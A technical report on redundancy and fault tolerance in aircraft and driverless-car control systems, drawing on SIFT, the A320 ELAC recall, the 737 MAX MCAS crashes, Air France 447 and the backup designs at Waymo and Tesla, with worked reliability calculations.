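Engineers at SRI International met this problem in the 1970s while designing an experimental flight computer for NASA. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes the project, whose name stands for Software Implemented Fault Tolerance. NASA was studying fuel-saving aircraft with so little natural stability that they would need computers to stay in the air. The target was less than one failure per billion hours, over ten-hour flights. No test could run long enough to demonstrate that, so the engineers wanted a mathematical proof. Such a proof has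 to cover even failures that seem very unlikely.

SIFT's processors had to stay within about 50 microseconds of each other, so they had to correct their clocks regularly. With three processors, the usual method was for each to read all three clocks and set its own to the middle reading.

In an example with invented numbers, clock A ticks at 0 microseconds and clock B, which runs a little slower, ticks at 10. Clock C is faulty, and its tick seems to arrive at −5 when A measures it and at 15 when B does. A therefore has readings of −5, 0 and 10, while B has 0, 10 and 15. Each clock's own reading is in the middle, so neither corrects itself. The two healthy clocks drift apart until their processors are no longer working on the same step, and the vote between them becomes meaningless.

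Wensley and colleagues report a proof that no method can solve this with three clocks if the faulty one can behave in any way. Four clocks are enough. Each clock reads the other three and collects the readings that the others took. For clock C, A has its own reading and those of B and D. If most of these agree, A records that value; otherwise it records C as faulty. B and D use the same three readings and reach the same result. All the healthy clocks now have identical lists, so they get the same answer when they discard the outliers and take the middle of what remains. Tolerating M such faults takes more than 3M clocks, which means four for one fault and seven for two.

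The extra exchange of readings overcomes the fault. It doesn't reveal the true time on clock C, but the healthy clocks only have to agree with each other.

Under a rule much like the one for the 777's buses, a SIFT processor could read any other processor's memory but write only to its own. This kept a faulty processor from overwriting good data in the others, though they could still read bad data from it. Each task ran on several processors, usually three, which voted on the results. When a processor failed, the software moved its tasks to the others.

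Moving the tasks was essential to reaching the target. The engineers estimated that a main processor would fail about once in 10,000 hours, or once in a thousand ten-hour flights. Three processors with no replacement would lose their majority on about three flights in a million, which is 300 times too often. With five processors, the first failure comes at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. If the system needs a time T to find the fault and move the tasks, and a second failure during that time is fatal, the rate of fatal double failures is:

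5 × 10⁻⁴ × 4 × 10⁻⁴ × T = 2 × 10⁻⁷ × T per hour

To keep the risk below one in a billion, T must be less than 0.005 hours, or 18 seconds. A computer can easily move the tasks in that time. The exposure time is far shorter than the flight because it runs only from the first failure until the software has moved the tasks.

NASA also paid for a competing design from the Draper Laboratory, the Fault-Tolerant Multiprocessor (FTMP), which did the same work in hardware. Its processors ran in exact step in groups of three, and circuits voted on every bit. Four cross-checked oscillators provided the common clock, in line with the rule of four. Separate guard circuits kept a faulty processor from taking over a bus, and a spare could replace any member of a group. This exact timing made even the smallest difference detectable. With SIFT's looser timing, processors ran the same task at slightly different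 moments, so one electrical disturbance was less likely to cause the same error in each.

The 777 uses parts of both approaches. Its computers, like SIFT's, run without exact synchronization, and they exchange their calculated commands before sending them. They all read the same broadcast on each bus, which makes conflicting readings less likely than separate wires would, though a weak signal could still cause them.

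### The A320 recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched nose-down at 35,000 feet, in smooth air and clear weather. The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation bureau BEA. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the NTSB text on the research site NTSB Reports (2025). The crew diverted to Tampa.

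JetBlue traced the pitch-down to ELAC 2, the computer that normally controls the elevators, and replaced it, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. According to BEA's notice, the pitch-down probably happened while control was passing from one ELAC to the other.

Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus told airlines to act before the next flight. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) reported that one version of the computer, the ELAC B, was vulnerable to solar flares when running software called L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier software on the same hardware did not have this weakness. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reported that L104 was a safety update designed to protect against loss of control in flight.

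The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half of the world's A320-family fleet. The fix, which took about three hours, was to return both ELACs to the previous software, L103+. Around 1,000 older jets could not take the simple update from the cockpit, according to *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025). Mechanics had to replace the computers on aircraft that could not load the software. Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting for the fix by 1 December.

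A fast particle from a solar flare or cosmic ray can flip a single bit in a chip, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, without damaging the chip. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026), by an engineer who helped write the main standard for aviation software, explains how aircraft are usually protected. Error-correcting memory repairs many flipped bits but does not protect data inside the processor. The main defence is a second or third channel, since one particle will upset only one of them. Software can add further protection, as on the landing gear of the Airbus A380, where Daniels and his colleagues stored every critical value three times so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the others.

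Daniels guesses that L104 introduced a function that the other channel did not check, and that the program did not keep enough spare copies of its data. His guess is consistent with a software change having fixed a vulnerability to radiation, but the public evidence does not confirm it.

The role of radiation is also uncertain. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which the European Union's aviation regulator issued in July, still described the ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor" and did not mention solar flares. It also allowed airlines to fit approved versions of the computer other than the one with L103+. The NTSB points to a concern with the design of the ELAC software, and its investigation remains open. Investigators also sent other components from the aircraft for testing and brought in LITEF, a German maker of inertial sensors, as a technical adviser,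 so they may be looking at more than the ELAC.

Whatever the cause turns out to be, the A320 had three other computers that could have controlled its elevators (ELAC 1 and two of the SECs), and they did not prevent the injuries. Backups help only after the fault is detected. A monitor can miss an error in a value it doesn't compare, and it takes time to act even when it compares the right value. Designers deliberately add a delay because small, brief differences between healthy channels are normal, and a monitor that reacted to each one would keep switching off good computers.

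Yeh's patent application shows how such a delay can work. The actuator control unit keeps an error score for each flight computer. The score rises whenever the computer's two lanes differ by more than a set amount and falls when they agree. The unit rejects the computer only when the score passes a limit. Raising the limit reduces false alarms but lets a wrong command reach the elevators for longer.

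A car has less room for that delay. At 100 km/h, a car steered two degrees off its lane moves about a metre sideways every second, and there is usually less than a metre between a car and the edge of its lane. The A320 pitched down for four or five seconds, but it was miles above the ground. A car may need fewer backup channels than an airliner because it can stop, but it has to detect a wrong steering command in much less time than that.

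## Sensor failures on the Boeing 737 MAX and Air France 447

Comparing processors, as the 777 and the A320 do, cannot reveal a wrong sensor reading that all the processors share, so the sensors need their own redundancy. The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors for the angle of the airflow, but a new control function used only one at a time. Air France 447, an Airbus A330, used three airspeed sensors, but ice blocked all three at the same time.

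### How MCAS worked

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737. At a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, the engines create extra lift that tends to push the nose up further. If the angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to counter this tendency. It activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. When the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabilizer, the horizontal part of the tail, to bring the nose down.

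A vane on each side of the nose turns with the airflow and measures the airflow's angle. Lala (2019) writes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that MCAS read only one vane on each flight, usually switching to the other for the next, and calls this arrangement a single point of failure. Alternating between the vanes did not make MCAS more reliable, because it still depended on one vane during each flight.

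When the reading was too high, MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second for 9.3 seconds:

0.27 × 9.3 = 2.5 degrees

The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels. If they did so and the reading was still too high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later. Boeing had limited each activation to 2.5 degrees, but repeated activations could add up to more. If the pilots reversed only one degree each time, the stabilizer would be 1.5 degrees out of position after the first cycle, 3 after the second and 4.5 after the third.

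### The two crashes

Lion Air 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left vane that read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The left vane was a replacement that had not been calibrated properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that MCAS began to push the nose down once the pilots had retracted the flaps, and did so more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The pilots trimmed the nose back up each time but did not fully cancel the last few activations, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

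Another crew had flown the same aircraft on its previous flight, with the same fault. The faulty vane was in use on both flights, although the vane in use usually alternates between flights. The captain turned off the stabilizer's electric motor with two cutout switches, turned it back on, and turned it off again when the problem returned. The crew then adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain reported warnings about airspeed, altitude and the feel of the controls, but none of these identified the vane. Boeing had designed a warning light for disagreement between the vanes. It learned in 2017 that the light was defective and put off the repair until 2020, according to a Reuters report that Lala quotes.

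On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines 302 left Addis Ababa, the reading from its left angle-of-attack vane jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees higher than the right. An airliner climbing after takeoff cannot fly at an angle of attack close to that, so even a simple plausibility check on the left vane alone should have rejected the reading.

After two MCAS activations, the Ethiopian pilots discussed the cutout switches and then apparently used them. The switches stopped MCAS, but they also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, which was the quickest way to undo what MCAS had done. The stabilizer was still pushing the nose down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim commands, which suggests someone had turned it back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.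 All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll for the two crashes to 346.

### How the safety assessment allowed a single vane

Aircraft manufacturers classify failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The class determines how rare a failure must be and how thoroughly the manufacturer must analyse it. Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it might reduce the pilots' control or increase their workload. The FAA's rule against single failures with catastrophic effects does not cover major ones, so this classification let Boeing rely on one angle-of-attack vane.

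Boeing based the classification partly on simulator tests in which it moved the stabilizer as MCAS would. The test pilots felt heavier forces on the control column and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate a faulty vane causing the movement. On the accident flights, the bad vane reading that activated MCAS also made the captain's control column shake, a warning of an imminent stall, and triggered alerts that the two sides' airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the pilots' response.

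Boeing assumed, following FAA guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds, and it did not study repeated MCAS activations, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The Lion Air pilots took longer than three seconds. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, it had pilots reassess the hazard in a simulator and kept the "major" classification.

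Boeing's reasoning was partly circular. It classified the failure as "major" because it expected the pilots to correct it quickly. According to the Indonesian final report, as quoted by the aviation site AirInsight, that classification did not require a more rigorous analysis. Such an analysis might have shown that a faulty vane would make a quick correction less likely.

The pilots were the second redundant channel, but the fault that triggered MCAS also made their job harder. Suppose, using invented figures, that a vane gives a false high reading on one flight in 100,000, and that pilots fail to recover from one MCAS activation in 10,000 if nothing else is wrong. Multiplying these rates gives one crash in a billion flights. If the extra alarms and repeated activations raise the pilots' failure rate to one in ten, the crash rate rises a thousandfold, to one in a million flights.

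The single vane was one of several causes. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). But comparing readings from the two vanes would have exposed the fault on both accident flights before MCAS moved the stabilizer.

### The repair

In September 2019, the FAA's deputy head told Congress that, under the planned repair, MCAS would not operate if the two vanes' readings differed by 5.5 degrees or more (Shepardson, 2019). The readings on the accident flights differed by about 20 and 59 degrees, well above that limit.

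MCAS is fail-safe if it switches off when the two angle-of-attack vanes disagree. Pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS, so a third vane to settle the disagreement would add little safety.

At the same invented rate of one false reading per 100,000 flights, and assuming that 1% of failures affect both vanes in the same way, comparing the two vanes would miss about one failure in ten million flights. That is a hundredfold improvement, and the second vane was already on the aircraft. However, a fault in either vane now disables MCAS, so pilots lose the function about twice as often as a single vane fails.

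Two other changes cover errors that the comparison misses, such as two vanes that are wrong by the same amount:

- **Limited authority:** MCAS can no longer move the stabilizer so far that the pilots cannot overcome it with the elevators.
- **No repeated activation:** If the pilots trim against MCAS, it no longer resets after five seconds and pushes the nose down again.

Neither limit depends on knowing which vane is faulty. Lala adds that the new software filters out incorrect vane data and that the disagreement light would become standard equipment.

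### Three airspeed probes in the same ice

On Air France 447, the computers used every airspeed sensor. The A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. It had three Pitot probes, tubes that face forward and measure the pressure of the oncoming air. The computers calculate airspeed from the difference between this pressure and that of the surrounding air.

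The probes were mostly well separated. Each fed its own computer and had its own heating controller. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reports no fault in the heating controllers. But all three probes were the same model and met the same cloud of ice crystals. Crystals can enter a probe faster than its heater can melt them and its drains can clear the water. The blockage lowers the measured pressure, so the calculated airspeed falls even if the aircraft has not slowed down. In the BEA's example, the airspeed reading falls from a correct 272 knots to 97.

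On Air France 447, the airspeed readings from two probes dropped within about a second of each other, and the third dropped about three seconds later. The flight control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds. If one differs too much from the others, they discard it and average the remaining two. If those two then disagree, the computers reject both. They also check whether the selected speed has dropped by more than 30 knots in one second. This check can catch probes that fail together because it doesn't depend on the probes disagreeing.

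The computers detected the problem almost immediately. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, and the flight controls changed to a mode that does not prevent a stall. Unlike the MAX, the A330 compared its sensors, but it had too few good airspeed readings for the autopilot to continue.

A vote can also discard the only correct reading if the other two probes ice up in the same way. The BEA studied 13 earlier cases of unreliable airspeed on A330s and the related A340. In two of these cases, two airspeed readings agreed but were wrong, and the crew was able to re-engage the autopilot.

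A rough calculation shows how far the probes were from independent. Suppose each probe ices up once in 10,000 hours (an invented rate) and stays blocked for two minutes (the BEA gives one or two minutes as typical). If the blockages were independent, two of the three probes would be blocked at once about once in 500 million flight hours. The roughly one thousand A330s and A340s could not have flown more than nine million hours in a year, even flying nonstop. Yet operators told Airbus of nine incidents in 2008 in which at least two probes had probably iced up.

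A better backup would have used a different physical measurement, because a fourth identical probe would have been exposed to the same ice. A different make of probe might have worked better, and the manufacturer's tests in early 2009 found that a newer model did better in icing. But ice crystals can enter any forward-facing tube, and in 2001 regulators had already ordered another company's probes replaced after similar problems.

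The A330 had some of the necessary information. Its angle-of-attack sensors worked, and its inertial units measured ground speed. Investigators later combined ground speed, wind and temperature to estimate the aircraft's airspeed, and the result closely matched the valid recordings. But the cockpit did not display the angle of attack, and the software discarded those readings when all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to work. This silenced the stall warning while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the speeds became valid again and the warning returned, making the response seem like a mistake.

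### Pilots as the last fallback

The loss of airspeed information did not by itself cause Air France 447 to crash. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet while slowing down. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The left display showed the wrong airspeed for only 29 seconds at the start, and all the probes had cleared by the time the aircraft hit the sea, a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected. In the BEA's simulation of the first minute without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft rolled gradually, but its pitch and altitude changed little.

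Airbus had assumed that trained crews would handle a loss of airspeed, so it classified the failure as "major", the same class that Boeing later gave an unintended MCAS activation. Earlier incidents gave reason to doubt this assumption, because investigators studied 13 of them and found no evidence that any crew had followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The crews had all kept control, which probably made the assumption look safer than it was. In March 2009, European regulators kept the classification and decided not to require new probes. Air France fitted the newer model to its first aircraft on 30 May, two days before the crash.

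Both designs relied on the pilots to step in when the automation or its sensors failed. A driverless car has no pilot to do this, so its designers have to classify each failure by what happens if no one responds. If Boeing had not assumed that pilots would respond, a false MCAS activation would have counted as catastrophic, and the company could not have relied on a single angle-of-attack vane.

Some of the remedies are also harder to apply to a car. Boeing could limit MCAS because the pilots had another way to control the aircraft, but a driverless car's steering needs enough authority to follow every bend. The A330 might have flown nearly level for a minute while its probes cleared, but a car at 100 km/h covers almost 1.7 kilometres in that time and cannot simply hold its course. It must either use other sensors that the same weather affects less, which is one reason to combine cameras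 with radar or lidar, or stop while it still has reliable information about the road ahead.

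## How much redundancy a vehicle needs if it can stop

A car that stops soon after a fault needs its remaining channels to work for a minute or so, not for hours. Lala, who helped design the FTMP flight computer, argued in 2019 that this shorter period allows a simpler design than an airliner's.

Lala treats cars as no less critical than aircraft. Steering and braking commands have to be correct and on time, as in a fly-by-wire aircraft, even after a fault. But after a fault the car has to work "only for a short time, and in a limited capacity", while it moves to a safe place. Lala concludes that limited function after a fault, with no single point of failure, "would seem to be adequate". In this report's terms, he is proposing a fail-degraded car.

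Lala's precedent is the automatic landing systems of the early 1970s, which could land an airliner in zero visibility. They had to be extremely reliable, but only for the last two or three minutes of a flight. Even so, each of his three examples had more than two computers. The Boeing 747 had three, and the Lockheed TriStar and the DC-10 each had two self-checking pairs. The computers had to last only a short time, but they still had to detect a wrong command immediately.

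### How safe the control system has to be

Lala starts from the death rate on US roads, which was 1.19 per 100 million vehicle miles in 2016. At an average of 40 mph, vehicles take 2.5 million hours to cover that distance:

1.19 ÷ 2,500,000 ≈ 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per vehicle hour

The rate was again 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024 and fell to 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), a projection by the US road safety agency. The 2025 rate equals 0.44 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour, or one death in about 2.3 million hours. For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99, or 0.40 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Lala's rounded figure is still about right.

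If control systems failed at that rate and each failure killed one person, they would kill as many Americans as road crashes do now. Lala rejects the view that any improvement on human drivers is good enough. He doubts that the public would accept machines killing people on that scale, and points to the reaction when a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. He says he aims to make autonomous vehicles as safe as commercial aviation.

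Aviation's figure for catastrophic failures, one in a billion hours, is about 400 times lower than the current road death rate. Americans drive roughly 80 billion vehicle hours a year, so at aviation's rate about 80 vehicles a year would still lose control, some of them harmlessly. Hardware failures can account for only part of whatever risk society accepts. The road death rate covers every cause, and a driverless car with perfect hardware can still misjudge what another driver is about to do.

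### One minute compared with ten hours

Suppose that each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and that an aircraft with two such channels makes a ten-hour flight. Each channel has one chance in a thousand of failing before landing. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million per flight, and spreading it over ten hours gives:

(10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ÷ 10 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

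That is a hundred times too often for flight controls, which is one reason why airliners have more than two channels.

If a car with the same two channels stops within a minute of the first failure and stays out of service until it is repaired, the rate of double failures is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, as for the two electric motors in the earlier example.

The car loses both channels about 300 times less often than the aircraft, although its parts are no better. (A minute is a six-hundredth of ten hours, but the first failure in flight comes halfway through on average, so the aircraft's average exposure time is only five hours.)

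### Shared causes and hidden faults

If 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other, the car loses both channels to shared causes at a rate of 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is about 3,000 times the rate of independent double failures. It also removes nearly all of the car's advantage over the aircraft:

| Two channels, each failing once in 10,000 hours | Loss of both channels, per hour |
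|---|---|
| Ten-hour flight, independent failures | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Car that stops within a minute, independent failures | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Ten-hour flight, 1% of failures shared | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Car that stops within a minute, 1% of failures shared | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Car that stops within a minute, independent failures, backup checked only every 1,000 hours | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Stopping quickly helps when a shared cause disables one channel well before the other, a case the beta-factor model ignores. If water seeps into two connectors and the second channel fails twenty minutes after the first, the car has already stopped. Stopping quickly doesn't help if both channels fail at the same moment.

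For shared causes to disable both channels as rarely as coincidence does, they could account for only about one failure in 300,000. A manufacturer could not confirm this by counting failures, because 300,000 failures would take three billion channel-hours to occur at this failure rate. The argument that the two channels are independent therefore has to rest mainly on their design.

The last row of the table shows the effect of a latent fault. The calculation assumes that the car notices the first failure. But suppose that the main channel does the driving, the backup waits, and only a check every 1,000 hours would reveal that the backup is dead. At a random moment, there is about a 5% chance that it has already failed:

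10⁻⁴ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

The car still stops within a minute of any failure it detects, but if the backup has failed undetected, the main channel may have been working without it for hundreds of hours. For a private car driven an hour a day, 1,000 hours of driving takes nearly three years.

Checking the backup at the start of every ten-hour shift would cut the rate to 5 × 10⁻⁸. A continuous self-test that misses one fault in a hundred would do about as well, if the 1,000-hour check found the rest. Both rates are still about 150 times the rate for a car that detects every failure immediately.

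To keep its exposure time short, the car also has to stop when the test finds that its backup has failed, even though it still drives normally and the passengers would probably prefer to continue. If it carries on for the rest of a ten-hour shift, its exposure time is as long as the aircraft's.

### The case for and against a third channel

A third identical channel does little to protect against failures with a shared cause, and the risk of two channels failing by coincidence is already tiny in a car that stops within a minute. By this reasoning, a manufacturer would gain more from making two channels dissimilar and testing them often than from adding a third identical one.

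The better argument for a third channel is that it helps to detect errors. A voter can keep sending the correct steering command while it excludes the faulty channel, so the car does not drift out of its lane in the meantime.

Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer (2022), in *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems*, compared designs with and without voting. They used a Markov model, which calculates how the probability of each possible state changes over time. A state is the number of sensors and computers still working, and it changes only when one more part fails. They gave each computer a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and each sensor a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, then varied how many of each the car needed to keep working.

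Arrangements that needed only one working computer and one working sensor survived longest, but the researchers ruled them out because these arrangements have no majority to show which output is wrong. Among the voting arrangements, those that needed two of four computers were considerably more reliable than those that needed two of three, and the researchers recommended that the car industry study them more.

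Their results also show that voting can make a neglected system less reliable. Counting only the computers, and with the failure rate they used, a group of three that needs two working is less likely to be working than a single computer once about 6,900 hours have passed. For a group of four that needs two, this happens after about 14,600 hours. A robotaxi that drives twelve hours a day would reach 6,900 hours in about 19 months.

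But the model behind those figures leaves out repairs and shared causes of failure. If every computer is working at the start of a ten-hour day, two-of-three voting fails on about three days in a million and two-of-four on about four in a billion. If 1% of failures had a shared cause, they would disable all the computers on about ten days in a million, so adding a fourth computer would reduce the total risk by a much smaller proportion.

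The same researchers then examined the individual parts. Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer (2023), in *Computer-Aided Design of Fault-Tolerant Hardware Architectures for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used fault trees, diagrams that trace a system failure back to the combinations of part failures that could cause it. They compared four processing paths in one control unit with two pairs of paths in separate units:

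| Combinations that stop the system | One control unit | Two control units |
|---|---|---|
| A single part | 2 | 1 |
| Two parts | 4 | 67 |
| Three parts | 112 | 144 |

The one-unit design had two single points of failure, a processor core and a power supply, both in the voting equipment. The researchers found that either design could meet their target of one failure in 100 million hours, which they took from ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic safety. The two-unit design would cost more because more of its parts would need very low failure rates.

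This comparison probably favours the single unit too much. The method gives similar parts identical failure rates, and the researchers acknowledge that dependence between subsystems limits what redundancy can achieve. They note in their 2022 paper that separate units resist shared causes of failure better because they can differ more from each other. A fire or a flooded housing might count as one failure in the two-unit car but as the loss of all four paths in the single-unit car.

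Cost is the main objection to a third channel. Lala accepts that fault-tolerant systems cost more to design, test, build and maintain, but compares this with the cost of an accident. He cites estimates that the 737 MAX crashes and groundings would cost Boeing about $2.2 billion, plus $1.2 billion for each month the aircraft stayed grounded. Those losses are a good reason to pay for safety, but not necessarily for a third channel, because the MAX already had the second vane that would have exposed the fault.

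### Cheaper backups

A backup system can be cheaper if it does less than the main system. Fu, Terechko and colleagues (2020), in *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*, considered triple redundancy too expensive for cars and proposed unequal channels instead. The main channel does the normal driving, a cheaper safety channel can replace it, and an emergency channel serves as a further backup. After a fault, the car may drive less comfortably or go out of service sooner, but it should remain safe.

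The researchers described the system in mCRL2, a language for modelling processes that run at the same time. They wrote five safety requirements in formal logic and proved that the model meets them all. Fu and colleagues point out that road tests and simulations could not check these requirements exhaustively. The proof covers every sequence of faults and responses that the model allows, including several faults in one trip.

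The proof can show that the rules for switching between channels meet the five requirements, which is useful because switching logic caused most of the problems in the F-16 flight tests that Butler described. But the proof covers only the model. The real software may differ from the model, or a monitor may miss a fault that it would catch in the model. The proof also gives no failure rate, so it cannot show whether the car would meet a numerical target.

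Unequal channels may also share fewer defects, since a simple backup, like the 777's direct mode, can do without the main channel's software.

Another way to save hardware is to use computers the car already has. In *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems*, Weiss, Younessi and Steinhorst (2023) simulated a car in which several computers run a mixture of critical and non-critical programs. If a computer fails, the others start backup copies of its critical programs and shut down non-critical ones to make room. With a balanced mixture, this cut the extra resources needed for redundancy by 80% compared with running every backup all the time, and the critical programs were just as reliable.

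The non-critical programs became less reliable in exchange, which matters little if they play music. But the saving depends on having enough non-critical programs to shut down, and a driverless car probably uses much of its computing power to drive. A backup program also needs time to start. That delay may be acceptable for planning a route, but steering needs another channel that is already running.

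### When the car cannot stop within a minute

However, Fu and colleagues note that finding a safe place to stop can take several minutes. On a motorway without a shoulder, the car has to reach the next exit. Driving through a ten-kilometre tunnel takes seven and a half minutes at 80 km/h, and fifteen if the damaged car drives at half that speed.

A car on a level crossing must clear the tracks before it stops. This may take only a few seconds, so its exposure time hardly changes. Even a prompt stop can cause trouble for others. In December 2025, for example, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars stuck, an incident listed by Steiner (2026) in *Intelligent Vehicle Dependability and Security*.

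Two independent channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours will both fail once in a billion hours if the car takes three minutes to reach safety after the first failure. If it takes fifteen minutes, the rate is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is five times too high. The second figure assumes the car is always fifteen minutes from safety, which is too pessimistic for most trips. If 1% of failures have shared causes, those add 10⁻⁶ double failures per hour, 200 times the fifteen-minute rate.

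The longer exposure time is therefore a strong reason to make the second channel more capable, but it only weakly supports adding a third. Even a very reliable backup is of little use in a tunnel if it can only brake the vehicle in its lane.

To meet this objection, the remaining channel should be able to drive on to a safe place. The design by Fu and colleagues includes a Detour mode for this purpose. Lala (2021), in *First IFIP Workshop on Intelligent Vehicle Dependability & Security*, drew the same distinction, describing affordable "fail-safe (not fail-stop)" control as technically feasible. He thought persuading the car industry to adopt it would be harder. An operator could also keep its cars off roads where the nearest safe place to stop is too far away, much as ETOPS limits keep twinjets within reach of an airport.

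A car needs more hardware to keep driving after a fault than to stop. Ferreira and Fallahi explored the difference by modelling a hypothetical Level 4 car with 18 main elements, made up of eight sensors, two computers, two networks, two power supplies and four actuators. After each fault, the model checked whether the car kept enough of its original performance. For perception, it required 70% if the car had to continue driving and 50% if it only had to stop. It also checked the front, rear, left and right separately, because a clear view behind does not compensate for a poor view ahead.

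When the car had to drive on after sensor faults, even the complete design failed the directional check in six cases. The worst was a radar failure in fog, which left the car unable to measure the speed of objects ahead well enough. The complete design passed once the car was allowed to stop after camera, lidar and radar failures.

They also removed the sensors one at a time. This caused 292 additional failures of the directional check under the original rules, but only 73 when the car could stop after any sensor fault. The hardware a car needs therefore depends heavily on what the car must do after a failure.

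Even when the car had more freedom to stop, the researchers could remove only the rear camera from its 18 elements, and no two elements could be removed together. Combining or moving sensors worked better. The cheapest design used the front lidar for part of the rear lidar's function and removed the rear unit, which cut the car's normalized lifetime cost by 5.55%. This design remained cheaper than the original under all 5,000 sets of cost assumptions tested, but it saved only 0.75% under the least favourable set.

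The researchers invented the sensor performance, safety thresholds and costs behind these percentages to demonstrate their method, so the percentages are not estimates for any real car. They also did not establish that a front lidar could physically take over from a rear one. They left out the cost of towing, interrupted trips and idle vehicles. The cheapest design relied on stopping after more kinds of fault, so these costs could cancel its saving.

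A backup that can drive through a tunnel needs sensors and planning software much like the main channel's, so the two are more likely to share defects. Steiner would ideally put the main parts of the driving system on separate computers of different designs, but he lists constraints that work against this, including cost, weight, power consumption and manufacturers' wish to reuse existing equipment.

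## Backup computers and sensors at Waymo and Tesla

Waymo and Tesla both put two driving processors in their driverless cars. Steiner would prefer that the two processors have different designs, but Tesla's are identical, and Waymo has not disclosed whether its processors differ. The companies differ much more in their choice of sensors. Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar, while Tesla uses only cameras.

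### Waymo's backup computers

In August 2026, Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in 11 US cities, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo details the custom chip in its autonomous driving system* (2026). Waymo's *A look under our trunk*, published the same month, compares the company's driving computer to "two independent engines". They normally work as one unit, and if one develops a fault, the other takes over.

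An airliner's engines share the work, so one alone gives less thrust. Waymo's processors may divide their work in the same way, or each may do the whole job. Waymo describes them as running "full parallel workloads", which could mean either. If each processor does the whole job, the computer is fail-operational. If they divide it, the computer is fail-degraded unless each processor has enough spare capacity to drive normally on its own.

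Waymo's overview of its driving system also lists a secondary computer that runs constantly in the background and brings the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. The overview describes the older Jaguar cars, so this computer may be part of an earlier arrangement or may be one of the two "engines" under another name. Waymo has not explained how the computer and the engines relate. The answer matters in a long tunnel, where a backup that can keep driving is much more useful than one that can only stop the car.

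The other backups cover different failures:

| Part of Waymo's system | Failure it covers | Closest aircraft arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Paired processors | One processor stops or detects its own fault | Two engines, either of which can continue |
| Secondary computer | The main computer fails | A simpler standby, like the 777's direct mode |
| Separate collision-avoidance systems | The main system does not react to something ahead or behind | A simple standby that can only slow or stop the car |
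| Validation layer | The main software plans an illegal, impossible or dangerous path | A command-and-monitor pair, as in each A320 computer |
| Independent power supplies | One supply or circuit fails | The 777's separate supplies for its flight-control electronics |
| Two inertial units, which track the car's motion | One unit gives wrong readings | A cross-checking pair, with no third unit to settle a disagreement |

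Waymo has not described any voting arrangement like that of the 777's three computers. When two processors or two inertial units disagree, the disagreement shows that there is a fault but not which unit has it. To identify the faulty unit, the car needs other evidence, such as a processor's self-test. For inertial units, the evidence could come from wheel speeds or from comparing lidar readings with the map.

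According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, the validation layer is a separate AI system that checks every path the main software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. It blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

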